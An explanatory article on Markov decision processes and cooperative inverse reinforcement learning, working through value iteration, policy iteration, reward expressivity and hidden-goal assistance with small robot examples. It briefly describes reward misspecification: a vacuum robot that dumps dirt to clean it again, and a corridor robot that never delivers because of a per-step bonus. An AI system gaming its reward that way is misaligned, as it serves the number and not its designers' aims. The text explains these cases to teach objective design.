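# Markov decision processes and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: planning with a known and a hidden reward

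## The parts of a Markov decision process, and what CIRL changes

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. At each step, a planner observes its current situation, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new situation, which depends partly on the action and partly on chance. The planner knows the whole model from the start, including the reward for every outcome. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s for problems such as machine maintenance, and it is now the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards.

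Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) keeps most of this model but adds a second agent and hides the reward from one of the two. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and earn the same reward. Only the human knows the reward, so the robot must work out the goal while helping to achieve it. Later papers tend to use the term "assistance games", and *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) treats the two names as referring to the same framework.

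### The five parts of an MDP

The small example below, about a workshop machine, uses invented numbers but simplifies a problem from Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957).

- The states, S, are the situations that can arise. The machine is sound, worn or broken.
- The actions, A, are the choices open to the planner. Each morning the owner either runs the machine or services it.
- The transition function, T(s′ ∣ s, a), gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. A sound machine that runs for a day stays sound with probability 0.8 and becomes worn with probability 0.2. A worn machine that runs for a day stays worn or breaks, with probability 0.5 each. A service makes any machine sound by the next morning.
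- The reward function, R(s, a), gives the number earned for an action in a state. A day's run earns 10, or nothing if the machine is broken. A service costs 4 on a machine that still works and 30 on a broken one.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 tomorrow counts as 9 today, and the same reward a day later counts as 8.1.

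"Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Whether a model meets this condition depends on what its builder includes in the state. If the workshop recorded only "working" and "stopped", the condition would fail, because the chance of a breakdown would also depend on how long the machine had run since its last service. Bellman included the relevant history in the state by listing, for each possible source of failure, how many items the machine had produced since someone last examined that source.

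A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. Its value, from a given state, is the expected sum of discounted rewards that follow:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Suppose the owner services the machine as soon as it is worn. The value of a sound machine is then today's 10 plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

V(sound) = 10 + 0.9 × [0.8 × V(sound) + 0.2 × V(worn)]
V(worn) = −4 + 0.9 × V(sound)

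These two equations give V(sound) ≈ 79 and V(worn) ≈ 67. If the owner runs the worn machine until it breaks before repairing it, a sound machine is worth only about 60. Servicing a worn machine costs 4 where a run would earn 10, but the state it leads to is valuable enough to make up the difference. An optimal policy has the highest value from every state, and planners can find one by value iteration, shown by hand in the corridor case.

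### Bellman's machines and Howard's catalogues

Bellman wrote his paper in April 1957 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. His planner could keep producing, inspect the machine for trouble, or replace parts without inspecting it first, and wanted the lowest expected cost per item. Bellman showed that, as the production run grows longer, the best policy settles into a fixed rule, provided that the states form a single linked system.

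Ronald Howard recalled in *Comments on the Origin and Application of Markov Decision Processes* (2002) that he met the same structure in a mail-order business, where the retailer Sears, Roebuck and Company had to decide which customers should get its catalogues. The model had about 50 states, with one transition per season, and the reward was the marginal profit less the cost of the catalogues mailed. The best policy differed from the one in use. It also differed from the policy with the highest immediate return, because a mailing affected which state the customer moved to next. The best policy was predicted to raise profit by a few percent, or several million dollars a year. Howard then spent about six months looking for a more direct way to find the best policy and developed policy iteration, a second standard method for solving MDPs, which he published in 1960.

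In both problems someone could take the reward from the company's accounts, but the reward is harder to write down for a machine that serves a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat a textbook example of a vacuum robot whose designer rewards it for cleaning up dirt. The optimal policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The fault is in R, since the planner correctly solved the MDP it was given.

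### The two tuples side by side

Mathematicians write such a model as a tuple, an ordered list of its parts. An MDP is ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩. A CIRL game is ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩, where the superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot.

| Part | MDP | CIRL game | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | S | S | Kept; both players see the state |
| Actions | A | Aᴴ and Aᴿ | A second set added |
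| Transition function | T(s′ ∣ s, a) | T(s′ ∣ s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | Kept as one known rule, now with two actions as input |
| Reward parameters | none | θ, one member of a set Θ | Added; the human sees θ, and it is hidden from the robot |
| Reward function | R(s, a) | R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | Shared by both players; the robot knows the candidates but not which one applies |
| Starting draw | a first state s₀, often left out of the tuple | P₀(s₀, θ) | Extended to cover θ; both players know the probabilities |
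| Discount factor | γ | γ | Kept |

CIRL adds a reward parameter, θ, which can be any information that determines what counts as success. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) suggest in *AssistanceZero* that in a programming task, θ could be the set of tests the finished code should pass. θ stays constant for the whole game, unlike the world state, which changes from step to step.

The workshop becomes a CIRL game if we add a robot helper and two possible aims for the owner. The owner either needs as many items as possible this month (θ = output) or plans to sell the machine and wants it in good condition (θ = upkeep). The owner still chooses between running and servicing the machine, while the robot chooses between feeding in material and oiling the moving parts.

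### One round of play

Before the first round, a random draw from P₀ fixes the first state and θ together. Both players know P₀, so the robot may know, for instance, that four in ten owners plan to sell. After the draw, only the human sees θ.

In each round, both players look at the current state and each picks an action. Suppose the state is "worn", the human runs the machine, and the robot oils it. Both earn the same reward, R(worn, run, oil; θ), and each sees what the other did. The transition function then produces the next state, and another round begins with the same θ. Some later versions change the order within a round. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), for example, the robot sees the human's action before it chooses its own.

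A solution is now a pair of policies, one for each player. The value of a pair is

J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

where the expectation runs over chance events in the world and also over the draw of θ. The optimal pair is therefore the best arrangement that the two could agree on before the human learns θ. A pair that does brilliantly for owners who want output, and ruins the machine for those who want to sell, gets credit and blame in proportion to how common each kind of owner is.

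### One transition rule for both players

A CIRL game has one transition function for both players, T(s′ ∣ s, aᴴ, aᴿ), which gives the probability of each next state based on the current state and the two players' actions together. For example, when the human runs a worn machine, it might break with probability 0.5 if the robot feeds it and 0.2 if the robot oils it instead.

The rule also has no θ in it, so a worn machine breaks just as often for an owner who wants output as for one who wants to sell. The two owners differ only in how bad the breakdown is for them. In CIRL the hidden constant alters only the rewards, whereas in contextual MDPs, a wider family described by Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, it can also alter the dynamics. Since θ is the only thing hidden from either player in the definition, both know T, and the robot doesn't need to experiment to find out what oil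 does.

Once the robot has seen the state and both actions, the next state carries no further information about θ, because its probability is the same under every candidate θ. Apart from anything the first state reveals through P₀, everything the robot learns about the goal comes from the human's actions.

### A reward the robot earns but does not see

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that both players "receive" the reward in every round, but they define the robot's policy as a function of past states and past actions only. The robot must therefore plan without observing the reward that counts toward its score. Laidlaw and colleagues define their assistant's policy in the same way.

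The reward has to be hidden from the robot during the game, or the robot would not need to keep learning from the human. Suppose that running a worn machine gives a reward of 10 if θ is "output" and 2 if θ is "upkeep". A robot that saw the reward after one such round would know θ and could ignore the human from then on. Without seeing the reward, the robot can still calculate what it would be under each candidate θ and average the results, weighted by how likely it thinks each candidate is.

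In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner usually starts without knowing the transition function or the reward function, but it receives a reward from the environment after each step and can improve by trial and error. A CIRL robot knows the transition function but receives no reward signal.

### Belief, and a human who sometimes errs

The robot's belief, b(θ), is its probability distribution over the values θ might have. It starts as the prior from P₀, and Bayes' rule changes it each time the human acts:

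new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(aᴴ ∣ s, θ)

The sign ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The second factor is the probability that a human with goal θ would have done what this human just did. To compute it, the robot has to assume something about how people act, and different assumptions can lead to different conclusions from the same observation. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* points out that the human can do the same calculation, since both players know the prior and see the same history. The human can therefore keep track of what the robot has understood so far.

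A common assumption is that the human is Boltzmann-rational, which means that better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes do happen:

πᴴ(aᴴ ∣ s, θ) = exp(λ Q(s, aᴴ; θ)) / Σₐ exp(λ Q(s, a; θ))

Here Q(s, a; θ) is the value of taking action a now and acting well afterwards, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the actions open to the human. The parameter λ, which other papers often call β, sets how reliable the human is. The human acts at random when λ = 0 and gets closer to perfect choice as λ grows. Suppose running the worn machine is worth 2 more than servicing it under "output", and 2 less under "upkeep". With λ = 1, the owner runs the machine with probability 0.88 under "output" and 0.12 under "upkeep". A robot that began at 50–50 and sees the owner run the machine moves to 88 percent for "output". With λ = 0 it would stay at 50 percent, because random behaviour gives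 no evidence about the reward. With λ = 3 it would be above 99 percent after one action, so if the owner had pressed the wrong button, the robot would be almost certain of the wrong reward.

### Two ways back to a single planner

A CIRL game turns into a simpler model if either of its two complications goes away.

If the robot knows θ, the game becomes an MDP. Because nothing is hidden and the players share one reward, a single planner can treat each pair (aᴴ, aᴿ) as one joint action. The workshop has four joint actions: run and feed, run and oil, service and feed, and service and oil. The reward is R with the known θ filled in, and T stays the same. If two joint policies are equally good, the players still have to settle on the same one, a coordination problem that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set aside.

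When the human's policy is fixed, a CIRL problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In this planning model, a single actor cannot see the whole state, but receives observations that depend on it and plans from a belief about it. Murphy treats the MDP as the special case in which the observation reveals the state completely. In general, the belief contains all the past information needed to make the best decision, but Murphy calls the exact computation "wildly intractable", and practical methods approximate it.

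For the robot in the workshop, the full state is the pair (s, θ), of which it sees only the first half. The human is now a part of the world that behaves according to a known rule, and the robot faces these transition probabilities:

P(s′ ∣ s, θ, aᴿ) = Σ πᴴ(aᴴ ∣ s, θ) × T(s′ ∣ s, aᴴ, aᴿ), summed over the human's actions aᴴ

θ appears on the left although T does not contain it. It comes in through the human, whose choices depend on the goal. The robot's best policy in this POMDP is its best response, the policy that earns the most against this particular human policy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also reduce the full game, with neither policy fixed, to a POMDP by another construction, which the cooking case explains.

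The papers differ on what the human's policy should take into account. Laidlaw and colleagues let it depend only on the state and θ, and cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. The corresponding result in the 2016 paper also allows the policies to depend on the robot's belief, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* says that the human's best strategy will in general do so. Including the belief fits teaching better, because it lets a person stop explaining and get on with the work once they can tell that the robot has understood.

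### Why inferring the reward is not enough

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the older method from which CIRL takes its name. Planning starts with a reward function and finds the best behaviour, whereas IRL starts with a record of someone's behaviour, assumes it was optimal or nearly so, and infers the reward function that the person was optimising. Even under that assumption, more than one reward function usually fits the record. For example, an owner who always services a worn machine when a breakdown costs 30 would do the same if it cost 300. Some IRL methods use an extra criterion to pick one candidate, while Bayesian methods keep a belief over all of them. In CIRL terms, the robot's side of IRL is the belief update from the fixed-human case, with an expert demonstrator as the human.

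Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough for a robot to watch people, infer their reward function by IRL and then act on it. The first is that the robot would want the wrong thing. A robot that watches someone in the morning will correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but if it adopts the inferred reward function as its own, it will want coffee for itself. The CIRL definition fixes this simply by making the human's reward the robot's objective from the outset. As the robot learns θ, it can serve that objective better, but the objective doesn't change.

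IRL's other, deeper flaw is the assumption that the human does the task efficiently while the robot only watches. Watching someone make coffee efficiently wouldn't teach the robot where the backup supplies are or what to do when the pot has been left on the hot plate too long. A good teacher would stop to show these things, even though it takes longer, and a robot that assumed the detour was efficient would draw the wrong conclusion. The robot could also learn by asking what the button with the steam symbol does, or by trying to make coffee under supervision, even if the first cups are undrinkable, but it can't do either if it only observes.

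In a CIRL game, explaining, asking and practising can be ordinary actions if the designer includes them in the action sets Aᴴ and Aᴿ. Taking them gives up some immediate reward, which is worthwhile when it improves what the robot does later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that teaching and learning need no separate bonus, because the shared reward already gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn.

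## A delivery robot in a corridor: planning when the reward is known

Three rooms are in a row, with an office beyond room 1 and a kitchen beyond room 3. A delivery robot in one of the rooms can go left, go right or wait. A move succeeds with probability 0.8, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. Entering the kitchen gives a reward of 10, and every other transition gives 0. The run ends when the robot enters the office or the kitchen, so both are terminal states with a value of 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

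The robot should obviously go right, but a planning algorithm has to calculate this from the numbers alone. The corridor is small enough that we can follow every step by hand.

### The Bellman optimality equation

Write V*(s) for the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s. Bellman's optimality equation relates the V* of each state to the V* of the states that might come next:

V*(s) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ ∣ s, a) V*(s′)], summed over the next states s′

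The bracket is the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards, and the best action is the one with the largest bracket. In room 3, going right earns 10 with probability 0.8, so its expected immediate reward is 8. With probability 0.2, the robot is still in room 3 a step later. Going right is therefore worth 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × V*(3), while waiting is worth only 0.9 × V*(3).

The bracket does not depend on how the robot reached its present state. There is always an optimal policy that picks one fixed action in each state, even if the planner can use memory or randomise (Christ and Yannakakis, 2022, *The Smoothed Complexity of Policy Iteration for Markov Decision Processes*).

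### Value iteration by hand

V* appears on both sides of the equation, so a planner can't compute it directly from the right-hand side. Value iteration starts with a guess, usually zero for every state, puts it into the right-hand side, and uses the result as the next guess. One such update of every state is called a sweep.

| Sweep | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
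| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 5.76 | 9.44 |
| 3 | 4.15 | 7.83 | 9.70 |
| 4 | 6.39 | 8.39 | 9.75 |
| 5 | 7.19 | 8.53 | 9.75 |
| Limit | 7.52 | 8.57 | 9.76 |

In the first sweep, only room 3's value rises, because only room 3 is next to the kitchen. In the second, room 2 has a neighbour worth 8, so going right from there is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 8 = 5.76. Room 3's value rises to 8 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 8 = 9.44, since a robot that fails to move can now try again. Room 1's value stays at zero until the third sweep because the kitchen is three moves away. After n sweeps, each entry is the most the robot can expect to earn in n steps.

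By the third sweep, going right is already the best action in every room, although room 1's value is still little more than half its final value. A planner often finds the optimal policy well before its values converge.

### Why the sweeps converge

Suppose two guesses differ by at most 5 in any room, and we run one sweep on each. For any given action, the immediate reward is the same in both calculations, so it cancels when we subtract one from the other. The averages of next-state values differ by at most 5, and multiplying by 0.9 reduces that to at most 4.5. Choosing the best action in each room can't widen this gap, so the updated guesses differ by at most 4.5.

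If one of the guesses is V*, which a sweep leaves unchanged, the largest error in the other guess must shrink by at least a tenth with every sweep. In the corridor, this error falls from 9.76 to 8.57, 7.52, 3.37, 1.13 and 0.33, faster than guaranteed.

V* is unknown while the program runs, but the program can measure how much the last sweep changed the values. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (Littman, Dean and Kaelbling, 2013), which dates from 1995, gives a stopping rule. Once a sweep changes no state's value by more than ε(1 − γ)/(2γ), the resulting policy's value is within ε of the best possible in every state. For ε = 0.1, the threshold in the corridor is about 0.0056, and the ninth sweep meets it.

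### Policy iteration

Howard's policy iteration starts with a policy and computes its exact value in every state. It then changes the action in each state where another would do better, and repeats both steps until no change helps.

The algorithm starts with a policy of waiting in every room, which makes every room worth 0. Going right from room 3 is worth 8, so the algorithm switches room 3 to going right. The new policy makes room 3 worth 9.76, because V(3) = 8 + 0.18 × V(3), and leaves the others at 0. Going right from room 2 is now worth 0.72 × 9.76 = 7.02, so the algorithm switches room 2 next, and room 1 in the round after. Rooms 1, 2 and 3 are then worth 7.52, 8.57 and 9.76, and the algorithm stops because no switch improves on these values. It has evaluated four of the 27 possible policies, and its final values are exact.

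### How the cost grows

With N states and M actions, a sweep of value iteration takes on the order of MN² arithmetic steps, because the planner averages over up to N next states for each state and action. Each round of policy iteration also solves N equations in N unknowns, which takes on the order of N³ steps. For a building with 1,000 rooms and three actions, that means about 3 million steps per sweep and about a billion to solve the equations. Both figures fall sharply when each action can lead to only a few places, as in the corridor.

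The number of sweeps value iteration needs depends on the discount factor. Littman and colleagues describe a choice between paying a lump sum now and paying 1 per step for ever. With γ = 0.9, the lump sum is 8.1 and the endless payments add up to 9 after discounting, so the lump sum is cheaper. But after n sweeps, value iteration has counted only n steps of payments, so it wrongly prefers the endless payments until about the 22nd sweep, when their total exceeds 8.1. With γ = 0.99, it makes the same mistake for about 460 sweeps. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) shows that even with a fixed discount factor, no polynomial in the numbers of states and actions bounds the number of sweeps needed to find the best policy.

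Policy iteration is fast in practice, and Christ and Yannakakis describe it as the usual way to solve MDPs. For a fixed discount factor, its running time is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. If the discount factor isn't fixed, the worst case is exponential. Researchers have shown this by building MDPs in which the successive policies follow the pattern of a binary counter. Christ and Yannakakis found that small changes to the probabilities and rewards don't prevent this. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) extends the exponential result to MDPs with no randomness and at most two actions per state. Linear programming, a general method for optimising under linear constraints, solves any MDP in polynomial time, but Littman and colleagues considered the algorithms with that guarantee too slow to be useful.

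All these results are for a given number of states, but that number can grow exponentially with the number of things the robot has to track. If it also has to track whether each of ten doors is open, the three rooms become 3 × 2¹⁰ = 3,072 states. With thirty doors there are more than 3 billion states, and even a single sweep requires a lot of computation.

### Moving the reward to the office

If the reward of 10 moves from the kitchen to the office and everything else stays the same, the values become 9.76, 8.57 and 7.52, and the best action is left in every room. The transition function hasn't changed, so the planner couldn't have used it alone to work out which way to go. A robot that didn't know which end had the reward would have to find out from someone who did, as in the next case.

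The robot's behaviour depends on the size of each reward as well as its location. Suppose the reward is 10 in the kitchen and 7 in the office. A robot in room 1 passes the office next door and heads for the kitchen, which is worth 7.52 from there. If the office reward is 8, the robot goes into the office instead. The choice changes at an office reward of about 7.71, so a designer whose small error puts the reward on the wrong side of that figure gets the opposite behaviour.

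Doubling every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, but adding a constant can. Suppose the kitchen is again the only destination with a reward, and the owner adds 2 for every step the robot spends in the corridor, as a bonus for staying on duty. Delivering as soon as possible from room 3 is now worth 12.2, while waiting forever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the robot never delivers anything.

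The vacuum robot that is rewarded for cleaning, and so dumps its dirt to clean it up again, comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook (2010). Suppose cleaning a dirty square earns a reward of 1, cleaning and dumping take one step each, and γ is still 0.9. Cleaning once and stopping gives a total discounted reward of 1, while alternating between cleaning and dumping forever gives 5.26.

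Russell and Norvig's better measure gives a point for each clean square at each time step, perhaps with a deduction for electricity and noise. With one square, cleaning it and leaving it alone is then worth 10, while the dumping routine is still worth 5.26. They advise designers to reward the result they want in the world rather than the behaviour they expect to produce it. Even so, a robot that does a mediocre job all day can, as they point out, achieve the same average cleanliness as one that cleans energetically between long breaks, and someone still has to decide whether that difference matters.

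### A task that no Markov reward captures

A better reward existed for the vacuum robot, and the designer only had to find it. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. If the hypothesis is true, a reward that matches the designer's goal always exists.

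In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea for Markov rewards, which depend only on the latest step. In their thought experiment, Alice writes a reward function to convey a task to Bob, who will maximise the reward. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies. A reward function then captures the task if, from the starting state, every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. They proved that no such function exists for some tasks, and that the same is true for some tasks defined by ranking policies or sequences of states and actions.

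One example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the state is just the robot's position, no Markov reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the others. Whether "up" is acceptable in one square depends on what the robot does in the other squares, and the reward for a move in one square can't depend on that.

A household version of their smallest example needs only addition. A robot walks back and forth between two rooms, and on each visit it opens or closes the blinds. The owner wants the blinds open in exactly one room and doesn't mind which. The state records only which room the robot is in. Let o₁ and c₁ be the rewards for opening and closing in room 1, and o₂ and c₂ the rewards in room 2. Starting from room 1, each policy's value is proportional to one of these sums:

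- Acceptable: o₁ + 0.9c₂ and c₁ + 0.9o₂
- Unacceptable: o₁ + 0.9o₂ and c₁ + 0.9c₂

The two acceptable sums add up to the same total as the two unacceptable ones, so whatever numbers the owner picks, the acceptable sums can't both be larger than both unacceptable ones.

The owner can solve this problem by including more information in the state. If the state also records the blinds in the other room, a reward of 1 whenever the two rooms differ works, but there are then more states to plan over.

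Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. Almost every setting they tried produced some sets that no reward could capture. The share that a reward could capture fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also gave a polynomial-time method that finds a suitable reward or shows that there is none. But a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments and no single reward that works in both, so Alice needs to know where Bob will be working.

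CIRL has the same limit, because its rewards are Markov too. If the state leaves out the other room's blinds, no θ represents what the owner wants, and the robot can't infer a goal that isn't among its candidates.

### When the reward hypothesis holds

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories of observations and actions, and between lotteries over such histories. A Markov reward that matches these preferences exists if and only if they meet five conditions:

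- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome C.
- Continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
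- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ(t), a number from 0 to 1 that can vary with the step.

All but the last come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. They guarantee a utility u for every whole history, and a designer could then define the reward for each step as the change in u. That reward might depend on everything that had happened so far, though. Temporal γ-indifference removes this dependence by making utility build up one step at a time:

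u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

The blinds don't meet this condition, because the robot should close them in room 2 after opening them in room 1, and open them in room 2 after closing them in room 1. The factor γ(t) can weaken or cancel a preference, but it can't reverse one.

Limits on side effects break independence. Suppose an owner wants as many deliveries as possible, with an expected number of collisions of at most one a day. Plan A makes 5 deliveries with 1 collision, and plan B makes 9 with 2, so the owner chooses A. Now suppose the owner flips a coin each morning, and the robot follows its plan on heads and rests on tails. On average, B makes 4.5 deliveries with 1 collision and A makes 2.5 with half a collision. Both are within the limit, so the owner now prefers B. Bowling and colleagues give an abstract version of this reversal for constrained MDPs, which maximise one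 reward subject to limits on others. A goal that penalises variation in the total reward breaks temporal γ-indifference instead, because the best next move depends on what the robot has already earned. As with the blinds, the designer can repair this second case by adding the missing information, here the reward earned so far, to the state.

Completeness is more open to dispute as a description of people. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has to deny that goals can be incomparable. Someone may be unable to rank a more just outcome against a more merciful one without valuing them equally, and a single number can't represent that distinction.

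Designers can use a reward with several components instead of a single number. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that such a reward can always pick out a given set of deterministic policies, which would include the two for the blinds. Bowling and colleagues reply that this extra power comes from breaking at least one of the conditions. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared 17 ways to state an objective and found none that was both the most expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. Markov rewards remain attractive partly because the Bellman equation works with them.

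Later replies have mostly disputed the theorem's scope rather than the theorem itself. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the five conditions but argues that open-ended evolution is a different kind of goal-directed behaviour from the one the hypothesis was meant to describe. On this account, an organism's final goal is to persist long enough to reproduce, and aims such as keeping a steady temperature serve that goal.

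In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare rewards to the syntax of a language. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviours in the same order. They also argue that goals combine in a way that behaviours do not. In the corridor, suppose one robot has a reward of 10 in the kitchen and always goes right, and another has 10 in the office and always goes left. If a designer adds the two reward functions and plans again, the robot heads for the nearer end, and room 2 is worth 8.57. If the designer averages the two policies, the robot goes left or right with equal probability at every step, and room 2 is worth 6.97.

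## The same corridor with a hidden destination: the human as part of the environment

The rooms, the office and the kitchen stay as they were, and a move still succeeds with probability 0.8. The reward of 10 is now in either the office or the kitchen, with equal probability, and the robot doesn't know which. Entering the wrong one earns nothing and ends the run. A person who knows where the reward is walks along a passage beside the corridor, where the robot can see her. At every time step she takes one step, toward the correct destination with probability 0.9 and the other way with probability 0.1.

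### Updating the belief and choosing when to move

Suppose her first step is toward the kitchen. She would do this with probability 0.9 if the reward were in the kitchen and 0.1 if it were in the office, so Bayes' rule gives

b(kitchen) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

A second step toward the kitchen raises the robot's probability for the kitchen to (0.9 × 0.9) / (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.988. Each step toward the kitchen multiplies the odds on the kitchen by 9, and each step toward the office divides them by 9, so one step each way returns the probability to 0.5.

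The robot starts in room 2, which is worth 8.57 when the destination is known. If it picks an end at once and ignores the person, it is right half the time, and the plan is worth 0.5 × 8.57 = 4.28. If it waits one step and then goes the way she stepped, the plan is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 8.57 = 6.94. The first 0.9 is the discount for waiting one step, and the second is the chance that she stepped the right way. Waiting is the better plan as long as she steps the right way more than about 56 percent of the time.

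Waiting for a second step before setting off lowers the value to about 6.2. Her two steps either agree or cancel out, in which case the robot has to guess, so its chance of picking the correct end is still 0.9. The robot does better if it keeps watching while it walks. The best policy waits in room 2 until she has taken more steps in one direction than the other, walks that way, and returns to room 2 if her later steps even the count. Value iteration over pairs of room and belief gives this policy a value of 7.31.

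Since the person's policy is fixed, this is a POMDP in which the robot is the only actor and θ is the hidden, unchanging part of the state. Her 0.9 probability is part of the model, just like the 0.8 chance that a move succeeds.

### The hidden-goal MDP

In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) gave this kind of problem a general form, the hidden-goal MDP. It is a tuple ⟨S, G, A, A′, T, R, π, I_S, I_G⟩. S is the set of world states and G is a finite set of goals. A and A′ are the actions of the person and the assistant, who take turns, and A′ usually includes doing nothing. T and R are the transition and reward functions, and I_S and I_G give the probabilities of the first state and of each goal. The person's policy, π, gives the probability of each of her actions for a given state and goal, and it doesn't have to be a good policy.

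A hidden-goal MDP is a collection of MDPs with the same states, one for each goal. The assistant doesn't know which one it is in. In each MDP, a transition combines the assistant's action with the person's response.

In the worst case, this problem is as hard as a general POMDP, even though only one thing is hidden and it stays constant. Fern and Tadepalli (2010) showed that finding the best assistance over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, even when each action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE-complete problems are among the hardest that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any of them. With the same restriction on outcomes, the corresponding problem for general POMDPs is only NP-complete, a class thought to be easier.

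The extra difficulty comes from the person, whose policy can be random even when the world isn't. In the proof, she and the assistant take turns setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false, and she sets hers by flipping a coin. Her hidden goal is one clause of the formula, and the reward is 1 if that clause comes out true. The assistant can be certain of the reward only if it can make every clause true however her coins land, and deciding whether it can is a standard PSPACE-complete problem. The assistant learns nothing about her goal from her actions until the end. Fern and colleagues call this pathological compared with realistic cases.

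### Help that a person can ignore

Fern and colleagues then studied a narrower model, in which the assistant offers to help with one action before each of the person's turns. She accepts if the action suits her goal, for a reward of 1, and otherwise ignores the offer without penalty. Finding the best policy is still PSPACE-complete, but a simple rule performs nearly as well. The assistant tracks which goals fit everything she has done so far, and offers the action that suits the goals with the greatest total prior probability.

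Every refusal at least halves the total prior probability of the goals left on the list. If the offered action suited goals with more than half of that probability, her refusal rules them all out. If it suited goals with less than half, then so did the action she took instead, because the assistant had offered the most widely suitable action. Only the goals that her action suits stay on the list, so less than half of the probability remains. With 1,000 equally likely goals, she can refuse at most nine times before a single goal is left. An assistant that knew her goal would never be refused, so the limit on refusals is also a limit on regret. No method can do much better in general, because in some problems every assistant's expected number of refusals is at least half the logarithm of the number of goals.

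The guarantee depends on the person's actions ruling out goals. The person beside the corridor sometimes steps the wrong way, so no number of steps can rule out either destination, and the assistant has to work with probabilities.

For such cases, Fern and colleagues solve the MDP for each goal separately and average the results. If Q_g(s, a) is the value of action a when the goal is known to be g, the assistant picks the action with the highest

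H(s, a) = Σ P(g ∣ observations) × Q_g(s, a), summed over the goals g

This rule, known as QMDP, values each action as if the goal would become known right after it, so it ignores the value of any information the action brings. In room 2 at even odds, it values a move to either side at 7.76 and waiting at 7.71, so the robot moves on a guess. If the robot then acts optimally, its expected value is 7.28 instead of 7.31. The loss is small because the person keeps walking whatever the robot does. Fern and colleagues likewise rely on the fact that, in everyday tasks, people's ordinary actions often reveal the goal quickly without any questions from the assistant.

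QMDP is still in use. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024) compared it with an assistant that helps with one goal drawn at random from its belief. QMDP was safer when the quickest route to the most likely goal would have put another goal out of reach. In the corridor, a QMDP robot in room 3 that considers the two goals equally likely values entering the kitchen at 5.55 and waiting at 7.77, so it waits. The random draw would send it into the kitchen half the time. But in the one puzzle where the inferred goals were inaccurate, QMDP failed, while the random draw sometimes picked the right goal.

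### Doors, recipes and folders

Fern and colleagues tested their assistant on 12 computer science graduate students in two simple games. In the first, a player crossed a grid of 49 squares to fetch wood, food or gold, and had to open a door before each move. The assistant could open one door ahead of the player. In the second, players cooked one of eight dishes from ingredients on two shelves. The assistant could do everything except pour ingredients or put them back, since pouring couldn't be undone.

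The assistant started with a Boltzmann-rational model of the player. In some versions it approximated the Q-values by rollout, simulating what would happen if it acted once and the player did everything afterwards.

| Game | Version of the assistant | Actions without help | Actions with help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Rollout, player model updated after each trial | 750 | 339 | 55% |
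| Doors | Fixed player model | 882 | 435 | 51% |
| Cooking | Rollout, fixed player model | 3,188 | 1,175 | 64% |
| Cooking | Fixed player model | 3,175 | 1,458 | 54% |

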